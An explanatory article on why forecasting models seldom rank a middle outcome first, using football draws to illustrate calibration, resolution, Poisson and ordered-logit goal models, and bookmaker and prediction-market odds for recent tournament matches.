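# Outcomes a Model Never Ranks First: Draws, Middle Classes and Compromise Candidates

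## What it means for an outcome never to come first

A probability forecast divides 100% among the possible outcomes of an event. For example, a statistical model might give a football match a 40% chance of a home win, a 25% chance of a draw and a 35% chance of an away win. The most probable outcome, here a home win, is the model's top prediction, or argmax. The draw is a middle outcome because it lies between two opposed results, as a hung parliament lies between majorities for two rival parties.

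Some models repeatedly give the middle outcome a reasonable probability but never rank it first. In *Combining Machine Learning and Human Experts to Predict Match Outcomes in Football* (2020), the test set contained 75 draws, and three of the four models predicted none of them. Those three models may be bad at predicting draws, but a good model could also predict none if a draw were seldom the most likely result.

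Telling these two explanations apart requires three measures that people often confuse. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If about a quarter of the matches to which a model gives a 25% chance of a draw end in draws, the model is calibrated at that value. Resolution is how far the forecasts differ between cases that turn out differently. A model that gives the draw 25% in every match has no resolution for draws, even if that figure is accurate on average. Recall is the share of an outcome's occurrences in which the model ranked that outcome first. If 25 of 100 matches end in draws and the model ranked a home win first in all 100, its recall for draws is zero.

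Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and have no resolution. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives an example from an experiment in which people judge whether a cell is a "blast", an immature blood cell. Half of the cells are blasts, so someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but the answers carry no information about any particular cell.

Recall ignores false alarms, a different weakness that the meteorologists' reference site *Forecast verification* points out under the name "hit rate". A forecaster who called every match a draw would have a recall of 100%. So the fourth model's recall of 26.5% for draws in the football test does not by itself show that it is the better forecaster.

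### The one-third rule

Three probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be below 1/3, so the largest is always at least 1/3. It follows that an outcome whose probability never exceeds 1/3 can never be first. At exactly 1/3 it can at best share first place with both of the others. (With K outcomes the bound is 1/K.)

A draw needs a probability above 1/3 to come first, but that is not always enough. Let d be the probability of a draw and s the stronger side's share of the remaining probability. The draw comes first when d > s(1 − d), or d > s/(1 + s). For two equal teams, s is 1/2 and the threshold is 1/3. In the 40/25/35 forecast, the home side has 40 of the remaining 75 points, so the draw would need more than 34.8%. If one side has four fifths of the remainder, the threshold is 44.4%.

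*Comparing probabilistic predictive models applied to football* (Diniz, Izbicki and colleagues, 2017) includes a forecast for a 2014 Brazilian league match between Grêmio and Atlético Paranaense. Their model gave Grêmio, at home, a 50% chance of winning, the draw 29.2% and Atlético 20.8%. The draw was the second most likely result, but it would have needed 41.4% to come first if the ratio between the two teams' chances of winning had stayed the same.

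### How a calibrated model can miss draws

Suppose there are 1,000 matches between teams of equal strength. The true chance of a draw is 24% in 900 of them and 60% in the other 100, say because a draw would send both teams through to the next round. In every match, the two teams are equally likely to win.

A model whose only input is team strength cannot separate the two groups, so it gives all 1,000 matches the same forecast. The forecast probability of a draw is the average, (900 × 24% + 100 × 60%) / 1,000 = 27.6%, which leaves 36.2% for a win by each side. The home and away wins tie for first place, and we assume that the user backs the home team.

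| Matches | True chances (home / draw / away) | Correct picks, always backing the home team | Correct picks, backing the truly likeliest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary | 38% / 24% / 38% | 342 | 342 |
| 100 draw-prone | 20% / 60% / 20% | 20 | 60 |
| All 1,000 | 36.2% / 27.6% / 36.2% | 362 | 402 |

About 276 of the matches end in draws, as the model forecast, so the model is calibrated. But it never ranks the draw first, so its recall for draws is zero and the user makes about 40 fewer correct picks, all of them in the 100 draw-prone matches. The user loses no correct picks in the 900 ordinary matches, because the draw is the least likely result there.

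Even a forecaster who knew the true chances would correctly predict only 60 of the 276 draws, a recall of 22%. The other 216 draws happen in matches where another result was more likely. Low recall for draws is therefore expected even of a very good forecaster, and the strength-only model, with a recall of zero, falls short of the achievable level by 22 percentage points.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, describe the same structure in medicine. A calibrated classifier gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it. Yet everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, and only 20% of the other half. They use the term "grouping loss" for the part of a forecast's error that comes from giving one score to cases whose true probabilities differ. They also found it in existing image and language models, notably on data unlike the training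 data. Among the 1,000 matches, the grouping loss looks small when measured by the mean squared error of the draw probabilities, which is 0.200 for the strength-only model and about 6% lower, at 0.188, for a model with the true chances. But because of the same missing information, the strength-only model makes a tenth fewer correct picks than was attainable.

The type of calibration also matters. Top-label calibration, a common version in machine learning, covers only the probability of the top prediction. For the 40/25/35 forecast, a top-label test would check whether home teams win 40% of such matches. A model that swapped the other two figures, giving the draw 35% and the away team 25%, would pass just as easily. As Perez-Lebel and colleagues note, this test gives no assurance about the smaller probabilities. An outcome that never comes first only has smaller probabilities, so it needs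 classwise calibration, which checks each outcome's probabilities separately.

### Why missing information leaves calibration intact

Any forecast that equals the true frequency given some body of information is calibrated, however little information it uses, so the strength-only model is not a special case. The matches to which such a forecast gives a 25% chance of a draw may have different combinations of inputs, but a quarter of the matches with each combination end in draws, because the forecast equals that frequency. A quarter of all the matches given a 25% chance therefore end in draws.

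Let Y be 1 for a draw and 0 otherwise, let I be the available information, and let the forecast be q = E[Y | I], the average of Y among matches with that information. Since q depends only on I, the average of Y among matches with the same forecast is E[Y | q] = E[E[Y | I] | q] = q, which means the forecast is calibrated.

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that a forecaster who uses everything there is to know about the match is calibrated, and so is one who uses nothing and always gives the base rate, the overall frequency of draws. Two calibrated forecasters can even disagree about the same case. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, mention one who puts the chance of rain at 60% and another who puts it at 30%; both can be calibrated because they sort the days into different groups. *Statistical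 Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) treats calibration relative to a limited set of information as often the more appropriate standard, because a forecaster may never have had access to the rest.

Missing information reduces resolution. A forecast based on less information is an average of more detailed forecasts, so it lies somewhere between them, and the extreme values disappear. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, proves that additional information never lowers resolution. He also shows how the pull towards the average depends on noise, using the example of a forecaster who has a noisy reading of the predictable part of some quantity. The predictable part averages zero and has a variance of 1. The calibrated forecast is the reading multiplied by 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance of the noise. If v is 1/2, the forecast is two thirds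 of the reading. As v grows, the forecast shrinks to the overall average, whatever the reading.

This pull makes draws less likely to rank first, because their base rate is usually below one third. If an analyst labels each of the 1,000 matches "ordinary" or "draw-prone" and is right 70% of the time with either kind, the "draw-prone" label covers 70 of the 100 draw-prone matches and 270 ordinary ones. Draws make up 31.4% of this labelled group and each side wins 34.3%, so the draw never comes first, even though the label is informative. If the analyst is right 80% of the time, draws rise to 35.1% of the group, against 32.5% for each side, and the draw becomes the top prediction in 260 matches. This adds only about 7 correct picks out of a possible 40.

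The analyst with 70% accuracy improves the probabilities without changing any pick to a draw. In *The role of the information set for forecasting*, Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove that more information improves the average score of an ideal forecast unless the forecast stays the same. They also construct a case in which extra information changes the full distribution but not one summary of it, a quantile. The top prediction is also a summary, and a crude one, so it too can stay the same when the probabilities change. When Diniz and colleagues compared five models on 1,710 Brazilian matches, scores based on the full probabilities differed significantly between the models, but the proportion of wrong top predictions did not.

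### Four situations behind the same zero

A model may never rank an outcome first because its inputs lack information, or because it has a structural limit, a property of the model's form that keeps the outcome from being the top prediction for any input. A model without a structural limit may still never rank a draw first in practice.

A model's formula can prevent an outcome from ever ranking first, whatever the fitted parameters. Suppose a model expresses the home side's strength as a share p of the two teams' combined strength, sets the probability of a draw at p(1 − p), and divides the rest between the two sides. Fitting the model to data changes only p, and p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4. The most likely of three outcomes always has a probability of at least 1/3, so the model can't rank a draw first unless its formula is changed.

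*Impossible with the parameters as fitted.* The model's form would let the outcome come first under some parameter values, but not under the ones training produced. *Stolen Probability* (2020) described how the final layer of a language model can prevent certain words from ever being the likeliest next word, whatever the preceding text. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) then introduced an exact test. For a word to come first, the model's internal representation of the text must satisfy one inequality for each rival word, and the test uses a standard optimization method to determine whether any representation satisfies them all. Of 150 public models, 13 had words that could never come first. All 13 were translation models, and the words were mostly rare fragments of text that hardly affect a translation.

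Some outcomes can come first only for inputs that never occur. Grivas and colleagues point out that an outcome can have a region of the input space in which it would come first, while the values the network actually feeds to its final layer never fall in that region. The same is true of a football model that ranks the draw first only when both teams have extremely low expected scores, if no real fixture has such low scores. Someone inspecting the formula would see that a draw can come first, but would not find a single case by running the model on ten seasons of fixtures.

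Some models can rank an outcome first but rarely do, because it is seldom the likeliest. The model behind the Grêmio forecast is an example. It takes each team's wins, draws and losses, adds one to every count, turns the counts into proportions and averages the two teams' proportions. Grêmio had drawn two of nine home matches and Atlético three of nine away, so the draw got 29.2%. Had each drawn six of nine, it would have got 58%. Nothing in the model keeps the draw's probability low, and Diniz and colleagues found its probabilities well calibrated. If draws rarely come first, it is because few teams draw that often, so the model does not need fixing.

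Zero recall on 75 draws is consistent with any of these situations. The average draw probability doesn't distinguish between them either. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a test of language models on football matches, draws had a mean probability of 24.7% and an observed rate of 27.9%, which is compatible with a draw coming first often, rarely or never. Draw probabilities that are too low are a separate fault, which a calibration test can detect. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) reports this fault in a model that corrects bookmakers' odds for their tendency to overrate outsiders. The model applies the same correction to draws as to wins, and the suggested reason for the low probabilities is that draws need less correction.

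When the obstacle lies in the method, it usually has one of three causes. The first is an independence assumption, which treats two quantities, such as the two teams' goals, as carrying no information about each other once their averages are known. This can undercount matches in which the two teams' scores move together and end level. The second is the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities, which may always give the middle outcome a lower probability than at least one of its neighbours. The third is aggregation, the way a system combines votes or preferences, which can exclude a compromise that most people find acceptable if it counts only each person's first choice.

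## Independent goal counts and the football draw

The statistician Michael Maher published the best-known model of football scores in 1982. It gives each team an expected number of goals, uses that number to calculate the team's probabilities of scoring 0, 1, 2 or more, and treats the two teams' counts as independent. The probability of a draw then depends only on the two expected numbers, and a draw is the most likely result only in matches with far fewer expected goals than usual.

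### How the model works

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible number of events when their average is known and one event doesn't change the chance of the next. If a team's expected number of goals is a, its probability of scoring exactly k is e^(−a) a^k / k!, where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k (and 0! is 1). A team with an average of 1.3 goals scores no goals in 27% of matches, one goal in 35%, two in 23% and three or more in 14%.

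Maher obtained each average by multiplying the team's attacking strength by the opponent's defensive vulnerability. Penn and Donnelly (2022), in *Analysis of a double Poisson model for predicting football results*, fitted a version without home advantage to three years of matches between European national teams. Its forecasts won the Royal Statistical Society's prediction contest for Euro 2020, so the model is still competitive after forty years. Penn and Donnelly note that its main simplification is to assume a goal has no effect on the rest of the match, whereas real teams change how they play when they fall behind or take the lead.

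A draw requires both teams to score the same number. Let the second team's average be b. Because the counts are independent, the probability of the score k-k is the product of the two separate probabilities:

P(k-k) = e^(−a) a^k / k! × e^(−b) b^k / k! = e^(−(a+b)) (ab)^k / (k!)²

Adding up 0-0, 1-1, 2-2, 3-3 and so on gives the probability of a draw:

P(draw) = e^(−(a+b)) × [1 + ab + (ab)²/4 + (ab)³/36 + …]

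The sum in brackets equals I0(2√(ab)), where I0 is the modified Bessel function of order zero, I0(z) = 1 + (z/2)² + (z/2)⁴/(2!)² + (z/2)⁶/(3!)² + …. The formula is therefore P(draw) = exp(−(a+b)) I0(2√(ab)). The Bessel function is only shorthand for the sum over drawn scores, but most statistical software can compute it.

### The threshold of 1.76 goals

Suppose the total T = a + b is fixed. The factor e^(−T) is then constant, and every term in the brackets after the first grows with ab. Since ab is largest when a = b, equal teams have the highest chance of a draw. That chance is e^(−T) I0(T), which falls as T rises because more goals leave more room for a difference between the teams.

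Between equal teams, the draw is the most likely result when its probability is above 1/3. Solving e^(−T) I0(T) = 1/3 gives an expected total of T ≈ 1.76 goals. Above that total, the draw's probability is below 1/3 however the expected goals are split between the teams, so by the one-third rule it cannot be the top prediction.

| Expected goals, both teams together | Draw | Each team's chance of winning, if equal |
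|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 46.6% | 26.7% |
| 1.5 | 36.7% | 31.6% |
| 1.76 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2.0 | 30.9% | 34.6% |
| 2.6 | 26.4% | 36.8% |
| 3.0 | 24.3% | 37.9% |

The threshold is lower for unequal teams, because the favourite's win has more than half of the probability not taken by the draw. If one team's average is twice the other's, the draw is the most likely result only when their combined average is below about 1.16 goals.

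Real matches have many more goals than this. *Evaluating Strange Forecasts* (Reade, Singleton and Brown, 2020) reports an average of 2.73 per match over two seasons of the English Premier League. At that average, even two equally matched teams would draw only 25.7% of the time.

Some fixtures could still fall below the threshold. In a league where the average team scores 1.365 goals (half of 2.73), two teams with attacks 20% weaker than average and defences that concede 20% less than average would each have an expected score of 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.365 = 0.87. The total would be about 1.75, and the draw would narrowly rank first. But weak attacks and strong defences seldom go together. In Penn and Donnelly's estimates for 55 national teams, the teams that scored little also tended to concede a lot. Maher's model therefore has no structural limit in the strict sense, because some inputs put the draw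 first, but those inputs are rare in league football.

### Why 1-1 can be the likeliest score

In a model of a football match, 1-1 can be the most likely score even when a win for either side is more likely than a draw. If each team has 1.3 expected goals, 1-1 has a probability of 12.6%, compared with 9.7% each for 1-0 and 0-1. The other draws (7.4% for 0-0, 5.3% for 2-2 and 1.1% for everything higher) bring the total probability of a draw to 26.4%. Each team has a 36.8% probability of winning, which is the sum over 1-0, 2-1, 2-0, 3-1 and many other scores.

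When a Poisson average is between 1 and 2, the most likely count is one goal. So 1-1 is the model's most likely score whenever both teams' averages are in that range, even if one team is clearly better. If the home team averages 1.5 goals and the away team 1.2, which add up to about the usual Premier League total, the probability of 1-1 is 12.1%. The probability of a draw by any score is 25.5%, compared with 44.1% for a home win and 30.4% for an away win.

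Historical results show the same pattern. In more than 500,000 matches that Reade and colleagues took from the website Soccerbase, the most common score was 1-1, at about 11%, while the most common result was a home win, at about 48%. A forecasting blog at the University of Reading describes a model that repeatedly predicted 1-1, almost always with a probability of about 11%. That probability is sound, but the blog also suggests that the forecasts may not have distinguished matches that finish 1-1 from those that don't, which would mean they had very little resolution.

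Reade and colleagues compared two ways of getting a single predicted score from such a model. One takes the most likely score, while the other finds the most likely result and then takes the most likely score that produces it. The second method predicted many more results correctly. The number of 1-1 predictions is therefore a poor guide to how often a draw is the model's most likely result.

### What the corrections add

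Statisticians have long suspected that the independent model gives draws too low a probability. Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and Torelli (2025) write in *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction* that Poisson models of goals often underestimate draws, and they set out several standard remedies. A correction may well bring the predicted number of draws into line with the data, but making the draw the most likely result takes a much larger change. For two teams with 1.3 expected goals each, the probability of a draw would have to rise by 6.9 percentage points to reach 1/3, where it would equal each team's chance of winning.

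In 1997 Mark Dixon and Stuart Coles changed the probabilities of only four scores. They multiplied the probability of 0-0 by 1 − abρ, that of 1-1 by 1 − ρ, that of 1-0 by 1 + bρ and that of 0-1 by 1 + aρ. Here ρ measures the dependence between the two teams' goal counts. A negative ρ moves probability from the two narrow wins to the two low draws, which raises the probability of a draw by 2|ρ|ab e^(−(a+b)) and leaves each team's expected goals unchanged.

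With 1.3 goals each and ρ = −0.1, the probability of a draw rises by 2.5 points to 28.9%. For equal teams, the total below which a draw is the most likely result rises from 1.76 goals to about 2.02, still well short of an ordinary match. At 2.6 goals, ρ would have to be −0.28 to make a draw as likely as a win for either team. The formula allows that value, since no probability turns negative until ρ falls below −0.77. The draw therefore cannot come first in such a match because the fitted ρ is too close to zero.

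**The bivariate Poisson model.** Dimitris Karlis and Ioannis Ntzoufras proposed in 2003 that each team's goals are the sum of its own count and a count common to both teams. Reade and colleagues, who used this model, interpret the common count as the conditions of the match, such as the weather or the time of year. It adds the same number to both scores, so it cancels out of the goal difference, and the match is drawn when the teams' own counts are equal. The probability of a draw is therefore the same Bessel formula, with a and b replaced by the averages of those two counts.

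If the common part averages 0.1 goals and each team's overall average stays at 1.3, each team's own count averages 1.2, for a total of 2.4, and the chance of a draw is 27.7%. The draw becomes the most likely result only if the averages of the two own counts total less than 1.76, which means the common part must average more than 0.42 goals. At that threshold, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.32.

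Researchers disagree about whether the two teams' scores in a football match are positively correlated once team strengths are known. Macrì-Demartino and colleagues call a positive correlation widely recognised. Boshnakov, Kharrat and McHale (2016), in *A Bivariate Weibull Count Model for Forecasting Association Football Scores*, estimated a slightly negative one for the Premier League, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of −0.05. The bivariate Poisson model cannot represent a negative correlation, so on data like theirs its best fit would set the common part to zero, reducing it to Maher's model.

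A related approach models the goal difference directly with the Skellam distribution, the distribution of the difference between two independent Poisson counts. The probability of a draw is again exp(−(a+b)) I0(2√(ab)), so without further adjustment the model has the same 1.76 threshold.

Karlis and Ntzoufras also offered a more direct remedy, called **diagonal inflation** because draws lie on the diagonal of a table with one team's goals along each side. Their inflated model takes the score from the ordinary model with probability 1 − ω and from a distribution that contains only draws with probability ω. If the ordinary model gives a draw probability d, the inflated one gives it probability (1 − ω)d + ω.

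This correction can make the draw the most likely result at any scoring rate if ω is large enough. For equal teams averaging 1.3 goals each, ω must exceed 9.4%. For teams averaging 1.5 and 1.2, it must exceed 15.7%, which would raise the chance of a draw to 37%. But FootyStats' *Football Draw Stats* (2026) counts 862 draws in 3,728 Premier League matches over ten seasons, or 23%. Maher's formula already gives 25.5% for the match with averages of 1.5 and 1.2, and 20% for one with averages of 2.0 and 0.7. Across a league of such matches, the formula already predicts about as many draws as occur, so an ω large enough to put the draw first would predict far too many.

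A different distribution of goals can also change the chance of a draw. The negative binomial distribution allows the variance of a team's goals to exceed the average, which the Poisson does not. An extreme case is the geometric distribution, in which each extra goal reduces the probability by the same factor. For two equal teams averaging T goals in total, it gives a draw probability of 1/(1 + T), or 27.8% at 2.6 goals. It raises the threshold below which a draw is the most likely result, but only to 2 goals. Real scores are much less spread out. In Reade and colleagues' two seasons, total goals had an average of 2.73 and a variance of 2.78, which are nearly equal, as in a Poisson distribution.

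Boshnakov and colleagues replaced the Poisson with a Weibull count, in which the chance of a goal can rise or fall with the time since the last one. They joined the two teams' counts with a copula, a function that links two distributions without changing either of them. Their copula can represent anything from perfect negative to perfect positive dependence, so it could make draws between equal teams arbitrarily common. But the dependence they estimated was slightly negative, which tends to widen the gap between the two scores.

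The Akaike information criterion measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower scores are better. Independent Poisson counts scored 6,650.0, independent Weibull counts 6,644.0, Poisson counts with the copula 6,638.2 and Weibull counts with the copula 6,628.0. This last, full model was clearly better than the independent Poisson, and in simulated betting on 1,020 later matches it returned 21.2% on the money staked on results, against 11.9%. Neither measure is specific to draws. On 1,140 matches outside the fitting data, the full model's draw probabilities were well calibrated and ranged from roughly 10% to 40%, compared with 20% to 80% for home wins. Near 40%, a draw could be the most likely result between well-matched teams, so the model may have ranked a few draws first.

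The table applies the corrections to the match with 1.3 expected goals each. The settings in the second column are illustrative.

| Model | Setting | Draw | Needed for the draw to reach 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Poisson | none | 26.4% | impossible at 2.6 goals |
| Dixon-Coles | ρ = −0.1 | 28.9% | ρ = −0.28 |
| Bivariate Poisson | common part of 0.1 goals | 27.7% | common part of 0.42 goals |
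| Diagonal inflation | ω = 3% | 28.6% | ω = 9.4% |
| Independent geometric counts | none | 27.8% | impossible at 2.6 goals |

When any of these corrections uses a single parameter for all matches, it raises the probability of a draw a little in all of them but doesn't identify the matches in which a draw is unusually likely. Reade and colleagues let the common part of their bivariate model vary with the day of the week and the month, among other things, and still found that a draw was not often the most likely result. To predict draws with any regularity, they added a separate rule that picks a draw when the probabilities of the three results are almost equal.

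### How bookmakers price the draw

Bookmakers are not tied to a formula, so their odds can help show whether the models miss draws that better-informed forecasters would rank first. British odds of 2-1 mean that a winning £1 stake returns £3, including the stake, so the implied probability is 1/3. The implied probabilities of all three results add up to slightly more than 100%, and the excess is the bookmaker's margin.

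In Reade and colleagues' 760 Premier League matches, the bookmakers' average probabilities, including their margin, were 46% for a home win, 25% for a draw and 32% for an away win. Bookmakers' draw probabilities closely match how often draws occur. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) compared the bookmakers' consensus with actual results and found an almost perfect straight-line relationship for draws (R² = 0.995). In *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, two standard models using only the odds, a multinomial and an ordered logit, also predicted numbers of draws that did not differ significantly from the actual numbers at any of five bookmakers.

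Yet Reade and colleagues also cite earlier research in which odds were of little help in predicting which matches would end in draws. The two findings are compatible: if nearly all matches get a draw probability between, say, 22% and 28%, the odds can be well calibrated and still have low resolution. *Combining Machine Learning and Human Experts to Predict Match Outcomes in Football* describes both bookmakers and traditional statistical models as typically poor at predicting draws. The difficulty extends to unlikely wins, since two of the paper's models failed to pick any of 47 wins by teams that bookmakers had given less than a 20% chance.

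The usual prices suggest that bookmakers rarely make the draw the favourite, though there seems to be no full count of such matches. *‘Unprecedented’ World Cup betting markets believe Mexico-Uruguay will be a draw* (Harris, 2010) gives 2-1 or 5-2 as the normal price of a draw in such a match, or 33% and 29% with the margin included. With a margin, at least one of the three results must have an implied probability above 1/3, so a draw at 2-1 or longer can't be the favourite. The price for the 2010 match between Mexico and Uruguay was 4-5, an implied 56%. The bookmaker William Hill said it had never before offered an odds-on draw (shorter than even money) in a World Cup group match.

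### When a draw suits both teams

A draw in their last group match would have guaranteed that both Mexico and Uruguay went through. By the evening before, £3.97 million of the £4.1 million matched on the result at the betting exchange Betfair was on the draw. Uruguay won 1-0, and both teams still went through. Independent goal counts are least plausible in matches where a draw suits both teams, because each team's willingness to attack depends on whether the scores are level.

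A shared incentive can make a draw much more likely without making it the most likely result. The United States and Germany both stood to gain from a draw in 2014, and Inpredictable's *The Betting Odds of a US-Germany Tie* (2014) compared the odds for their match with a rule of thumb. The two teams' odds of winning, written as profit per unit staked, usually multiply to about 2.9. The independent Poisson model explains this figure, since equal teams averaging 1.3 goals each have fair odds of 1.72, which multiply to about 2.95. A higher product means a likelier draw. The tournament average up to then was 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the product for this match was 6.5, seven standard deviations higher. The implied chance of a draw was about 35%. But Germany, which went on to win 1-0, had about six sevenths of the remaining probability, so the draw would have needed 46% to be the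 most likely result.

The 2026 World Cup produced more of these matches, because eight of the twelve third-placed teams also went through. Townsend (2026) reported that the price of a draw had fallen sharply for both Paraguay v Australia and Algeria v Austria. Squawka (2026) listed bet365's odds for Paraguay v Australia, which imply probabilities of 33% for Paraguay, 43% for the draw and 24% for Australia after the bookmaker's margin is removed.

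Caution alone could explain part of that 43%, since two teams that take fewer risks score fewer goals, and the independent model then gives more draws. We can estimate how much from the market in total goals. Nine days before the match, Kalshi's *Paraguay vs Australia* (2026), a prediction market page, showed a 42% chance of three or more goals. Under a Poisson distribution, that corresponds to about 2.4 expected goals and a draw probability of at most 28%. By the time of the bet365 odds, the implied chance of two goals or fewer was 73%, which corresponds to about 1.8 expected goals and a draw probability of at most 33%. Lower scoring therefore accounts for about 5 points of the increase. The independent model can't explain the other 10 points or so, because it would need an expected total of only 1.15 goals to reach 43%. The likely reason is that bettors expected the teams to settle for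 a draw if they were level. The match ended 0-0, and beIN Sports' *Paraguay 0-0 Australia* (2026) valued the chances at only 0.25 goals for Paraguay and 0.58 for Australia.

Algeria v Austria shows what a model misses without the group table. Before the match, Donnohue's *Algeria vs Austria prediction* (2026) explained that a draw would take both teams through. PlayersB's *Algeria vs Austria* (2026), a forecast based on Elo ratings, which measure team strength from past results, gave Algeria 31%, the draw 27% and Austria 42%. On 22 June the prediction market Polymarket had the draw at 31.5%, behind Austria, according to CryptoSlate's *Algeria vs. Austria* (2026). Topend Sports' *Algeria vs Austria World Cup Prediction* (2026) listed later odds from two bookmakers. Both had the draw as favourite, and one bookmaker's odds implied a 40% probability after removing the margin. Prokerala's *FIFA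 WC* (2026) reports that the match finished 3-3 after a very late Austrian equaliser, so this draw did not come from a lack of goals.

| Match | Market's chance of a draw | Draw favourite? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico v Uruguay, 2010 | 56%, margin included | Yes | Uruguay won 1-0 |
| United States v Germany, 2014 | about 35% | No | Germany won 1-0 |
| Paraguay v Australia, 2026 | 43% | Yes | 0-0 |
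| Algeria v Austria, 2026 | 40% | Yes | 3-3 |

Two draws in four matches is about what these prices imply, but four matches are far too few to test them. The prices show that a well-informed forecaster sometimes ranks the draw first by a clear margin.

The incentive can also favour one particular score. At Euro 2004, Denmark and Sweden knew that a draw of 2-2 or higher would take them both through and eliminate Italy. They drew 2-2, a score with a probability of 5.3% in the independent model with 1.3 goals each. In other matches the incentive favours a win. In 1982 a narrow West German win over Austria suited both teams, and West Germany won 1-0. *Fixing match-fixing* (Chater, 2021) uses that match as an example of how a group schedule can lead to unethical and unattractive play. A football model therefore needs information about which results each team can accept. With that information,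 the inflation parameter ω could be close to zero in ordinary league matches and large in the few where a draw suits both sides.

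## Ordered outcomes and the narrow middle category

Many football models forecast the result directly, without modelling goals. These ordered models place each match on a single scale from a clear away win to a clear home win, and treat a stretch in the middle as a draw. They suit any outcome with a natural order, including the balance of seats in a parliament. The middle outcome can be the top prediction only if its stretch of the scale is wide enough compared with the random error in the forecast.

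### One scale and two thresholds

Let μ be the model's estimate of the home side's advantage. The match's actual position on the scale is μ plus a random error. A position below −c means an away win, a position above c means a home win, and anything in between is a draw.

In an ordered logit model, the error follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. Its cumulative probability, the chance that the error is below x, is F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The three forecasts are then:

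P(away win) = F(−c − μ)

P(draw) = F(c − μ) − F(−c − μ)

P(home win) = 1 − F(c − μ)

The draw's probability is the chance of falling below the upper threshold minus the chance of falling below the lower one. With c = 0.51 and μ = 0.105, the formulas give 40% for a home win, 25% for a draw and 35% for an away win. An ordered probit model works the same way but uses the normal distribution. Fitted thresholds are seldom symmetric around zero, but measuring μ from their midpoint makes them symmetric, with c equal to half the distance between them.

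Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation*, use an ordered logit as the last step of their model. They adjust team ratings for home advantage, margins of victory, how far a team dominated its matches, and squad changes between seasons. These adjustments affect the draw probability only through a single number, the difference in strength between the two teams. Two cautious, low-scoring teams therefore get the same draw probability as two high-scoring teams with the same difference in strength, whereas a model of goal counts would give the two matches different probabilities.

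### The ln 2 condition

For a given c, the draw is most likely when μ = 0, because the logistic curve is highest in the middle and the draw's stretch is then centred on the peak. Its probability at that point is

P(draw) = F(c) − F(−c) = (e^c − 1)/(e^c + 1),

while each side's chance of winning is 1/(e^c + 1). The draw is ahead when e^c − 1 > 1, which means c > ln 2, or about 0.693. If c is smaller than that, even the most evenly balanced match has a draw probability below 1/3, so by the one-third rule the draw cannot come first in any match.

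When c is above ln 2, a draw is the most likely outcome for matches that are close enough to even. Comparing the probability of a draw with the stronger side's probability of winning gives the condition |μ| < ln(e^c − 2e^(−c)).

| Half-width c | Draw probability between equal teams | Matches in which the draw comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 19.7% | none |
| 0.51 | 25.0% | none |
| 0.60 | 29.1% | none |
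| 0.693 (ln 2) | 33.3% | none (three-way tie at μ = 0) |
| 0.855 | 40.3% | \|μ\| below 0.41 |
| 1.00 | 46.2% | \|μ\| below 0.68 |

An ordered model can rank the draw first, but a fitted c below 0.693 rules this out for every pair of teams, however accurately their strengths are estimated.

### What a 25% draw rate implies

If equal teams draw 25% of the time, c is ln(5/3), or 0.51, well below the required 0.693. But a league's draw rate also includes unequal matches, which end in draws less often, so a league-wide rate of 25% means that c is at least 0.51.

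How much higher depends on how well the model separates strong teams from weak ones. The calculation is easiest in the probit version, where the error has a variance of 1. A third of a normal distribution lies within 0.431 standard deviations of its centre, so the draw can lead only if c is above 0.431. Suppose that μ also varies normally from match to match, with an average of zero and a variance of s². Positions on the scale then have a total variance of 1 + s², and a draw rate of 25% requires c = 0.319 × √(1 + s²). This exceeds 0.431 only if s² is above 0.83. In other words, what the model knows before the match would have to account for more than 45% of the variance in positions. (With an average home advantage that makes the overall rates 45/25/30, the figure is 43%.)

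Football models usually explain less than that. Csurilla and Csató (2026), in *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions*, fitted an ordered probit to 1,394 Champions League and Europa League matches, using Elo ratings and squad market values to measure team strength. The coefficients imply that these two measures together account for about 27% of the variance. If a quarter of such matches end in draws, c is about 0.37 and the most draw-prone match possible has a 29% chance of a draw. So a typical pre-match model never ranks the draw first, but this is because the draw rate is low and information about the teams is limited.

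A fitted model of Serie A, the top Italian league, can rank the draw first. *Strategic Play and Home Advantage* (2025), which examines coaches' tactics, reports ordered-logit thresholds of −1.54 and 0.17. Half the distance between them is 0.855, so the draw would come first in any match with |μ| below 0.41. At that boundary, the draw and the stronger side each have 39% and the weaker side has 22%. With all the explanatory variables set to zero, a home win comes first at 45.8%, ahead of a draw at 36.6% and an away win at 17.7%. That baseline need not resemble a real fixture, and neither threshold differed significantly from zero. Whether an ordered logit can predict draws depends on its two fitted thresholds, so it can't be judged from the model's name alone.

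### Variables that signal a draw

Widening the middle stretch, like applying a single-parameter correction to a goal model, raises the draw probability in all evenly balanced matches, not just in those where a higher probability is warranted. Hvattum (2017) explains in *Ordinal versus nominal regression models and the problem of correctly predicting draws* why the usual ordered model can't make full use of information that identifies those matches.

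The obstacle is an assumption called **proportional odds**. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and log odds are their logarithm. An ordered logit compares a home win with anything else, and an away win with anything else. Each explanatory variable has the same coefficient in both comparisons, so one that raises the log odds of a home win by 0.5 must lower the log odds of an away win by 0.5. A variable that signals a draw without favouring either side would need to lower both.

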